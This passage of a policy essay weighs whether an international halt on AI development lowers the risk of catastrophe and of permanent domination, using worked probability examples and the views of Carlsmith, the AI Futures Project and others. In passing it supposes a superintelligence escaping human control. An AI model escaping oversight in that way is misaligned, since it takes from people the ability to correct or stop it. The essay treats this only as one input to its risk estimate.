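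The AI Futures Project makes a similar argument for Plan A. In passages quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040*, an unofficial guide, the project recommends the plan to anyone worried about concentrated power, except those who would hold that power without the plan. The project therefore expects the leading AI companies to oppose it.

The race ends in domination only if somebody builds a superintelligence, it obeys its makers, and they use it to rule others permanently. Suppose, for illustration, that the chances of these steps are 80, 50 and 10 percent. Multiplying them gives a 4 percent risk of domination without any enforcement. If a regime eliminated that risk but created a 3 percent risk of abuse by enforcers, x would be minus 1 percentage point, and the regime would reduce both dangers.

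The second step is a problem for people who are very pessimistic about alignment. The more likely a superintelligence is to escape control, the less likely anyone is to rule through it. If the chance that it obeyed were 5 percent instead of 50, the risk of domination from the race would fall to 0.4 percent, and the same regime would raise that risk by 2.6 points. Such a pessimist would still have a strong case for the regime, because p would be very high, but could no longer argue that it lowers the risk of tyranny.

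The race might also produce several winners who could restrain one another, since rivals currently match leading models within months. But a lead of a few months might still be decisive if progress accelerated. In the scenario *AI 2040*, without a slowdown, AI would take about two months to advance from outperforming the best human experts to superintelligence. A company three months ahead could then reach superintelligence before its rivals had AI that outperformed the best human experts.

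#### If a halt only postpones the contest

A halt reduces the race's risk of domination only if the race never resumes or is less dangerous when it does. In the example with a 4 percent risk, if half of that risk returned after the halt, the regime would remove 2 points and add 3, so x would be plus 1. If all of it returned, the regime would remove nothing and x would be plus 3.

Scher and colleagues want governments to use the halt to build institutions that could control superintelligence. They suggest that leaders could keep the restrictions until they had dealt with concentrated power. But they also suggest a globally monitored AI development project as a possible condition for lifting the restrictions. If that meant a single project for the whole world, the halt could end in the kind of merger Carlsmith fears.

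The AI Futures Project thinks that even a well-run halt "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so into another dangerous race". It cites the START treaties on nuclear weapons, which collapsed after about 30 years. If an AI agreement failed in the same way, the institutions governments had built might survive, or a crisis might end them.

The next race could also have different leaders. Carlsmith warns that democratic countries may lose their lead through restraint, letting authoritarian ones gain lasting military and economic dominance. Americans who fear Chinese domination would count this as an increase in x, but Chinese officials, who fear American domination, might count it as a decrease. The two governments could therefore agree on every forecast and still disagree about whether the regime made the world safer.

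### How the risk builds up

Enforcement powers may outlast the protection they provide, because dangerous systems become harder to detect as they need fewer chips. Suppose officials have a 0.2 percent chance each year of abusing their powers irreversibly. Over 30 years, the risk would be 1 − 0.998<sup>30</sup>, or 5.8 percent, which would more than cancel the 5 percentage points of protection in the first example.

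To see how much the timing matters, suppose AI has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a regime halves that chance for the eight years that detection works. The chance of a catastrophe during those years is then 3.9 percent instead of 7.7, a reduction of 3.8 points. The table compares this reduction with the accumulated risk of abuse, with w set to 1.

| Years that officials keep the powers | Protection gained in the first eight years | Accumulated risk of abuse | Balance |
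|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.8 points | 1.6 points | +2.2 |
| 20 | 3.8 points | 3.9 points | −0.1 |
| 30 | 3.8 points | 5.8 points | −2.0 |

The 3.8 points may also overstate the benefit. If nobody made progress on safety in those eight years, the regime might only delay a catastrophe instead of preventing it.

The yearly risk of abuse is also a guess. Caplan's estimate of 5 percent over a thousand years is about 0.005 percent a year, one-fortieth of the figure used here, though he was not estimating the effect of AI enforcement. The risk could fall as courts and auditors learned to catch misuse, or rise if inspectors began searching small businesses and homes for chips.

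Carlsmith makes a related calculation about delaying superintelligence. During the delay, people remain exposed to other threats to humanity's future, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, for which he uses a figure of 0.1 percent a year. If a safe superintelligence would eliminate these threats, another year's delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points. A 0.2 percent yearly risk of abuse would raise that requirement to 0.3 points, again taking w as 1.

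The requirement is higher for someone who considers only people alive today. About 0.75 percent of them die each year (60 million of 8 billion), and some might have lived much longer if a safe superintelligence had helped them. Carlsmith describes a 2026 analysis by Bostrom that considers only the interests of people alive today and generally favours a delay of a few years at most. This holds even if the initial risk from AI is 99 percent, because the benefit of waiting depends on how quickly the risk falls. Carlsmith thinks ignoring future generations would be a serious moral mistake. He expects safety research to justify a delay of at least a few years, though perhaps not decades.

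### Whether a halt would end

Some people fear that a halt would last forever. Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, thinks this is unlikely. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Grace compares the worry to that of a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames for fear of never being warm again. If advanced AI is so valuable, people probably won't forget about it.

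wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that restarting would be difficult. Much of AI's recent progress came from rapidly growing investment, and a pause could frighten investors away for years. After that, progress would depend mainly on chips getting better. But better chips would also make a restart cheaper, so this is a stronger argument for expecting a long delay than a permanent one. Supporters of enforcement usually worry about the opposite problem, that somebody will restart too soon.

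Even if Grace is right, the enforcement powers might not end when AI development resumes. Governments could lift a ban on training but keep the chip register, the halt switches and the list of researchers. Plan A would let AI progress resume under a joint ceiling, so governments would still need most of those powers.

An agreement could therefore set separate conditions for ending the restrictions and for ending the powers. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once there is broad consensus that alignment methods work and there are strong controls on misuse. The AI Futures Project thinks the best kind of halt would be openly temporary from the start, with several years spent planning how to resume safely. Carlsmith warns against demanding something close to proof of safety, because every year of waiting carries risks.

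The powers could expire when independent tests showed that inspectors could no longer find forbidden training runs. In the eight-year example, ending them then would leave a gain of 2.2 points, while keeping them for 30 years would produce a loss of 2.0. Powers that can't find violators provide little protection, although supporters of a halt could object that detection would fail just when many more people could build dangerous systems. Governments would have to ask for wider powers, and the treaty could require them to make that case openly instead of extending the old ones by default. But an expiry date may not be enough on its own, as Section 702 showed.

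### Comparing domination with extinction

People who agree on all the probabilities can still disagree about w. One reason to put it below 1 is that people living under a dictatorship might eventually regain their freedom, whereas extinction is permanent. Another is that a ruler with a superintelligence might be able to make everyone prosperous while giving up little, though nobody could be sure that the ruler would.

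80,000 Hours takes a darker view, describing permanent totalitarianism as "a fate as bad (or even worse) than extinction". The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years. A permanent regime could keep billions of people in terror, with almost no hope that their descendants would live differently. If AI systems can suffer, the regime could mistreat them too.

The answer depends heavily on whether people could reverse the domination. Suppose permanent domination is as bad as extinction, but domination that eventually ends is only a tenth as bad. If domination has a 70 percent chance of ending, w is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 0.37. In the first example, the regime could then add as much as 13.5 points of domination risk instead of 5. But if x already includes only irreversible domination, reducing w for the same reason would count reversibility twice.

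History gives some reason to expect a tyranny to end. According to 80,000 Hours, no oppressive regime has lasted unchanged for more than a century or so, though advanced AI could remove the pressures that ended past regimes. The form of the regime also matters, because Plan A would leave two rival powers, while a single world authority would have no foreign rival. This is a reason to use a higher w for the single authority, even if it were no more likely to become tyrannical.

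Carlsmith thinks some people concerned about AI safety have been too quick to dismiss the danger of permanent authoritarianism. They may doubt that it could be nearly as bad as extinction, or that anyone could control a superintelligence. He doubts that either danger is safe to ignore, though he does not decide which deserves priority.

The right value of w also depends on which disasters p covers. Bostrom's definition of devastation includes disasters that kill 15 percent of humanity, from which the survivors might recover. Permanent domination could be several times worse than such a disaster. If w were 3, a regime that removed 5 points of this risk could add only about 1.7 points of domination risk before doing more harm than good. Governments that win support for a regime by warning of extinction, but use it mainly against recoverable disasters, would have to keep its domination risk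 much lower than if it prevented extinction.
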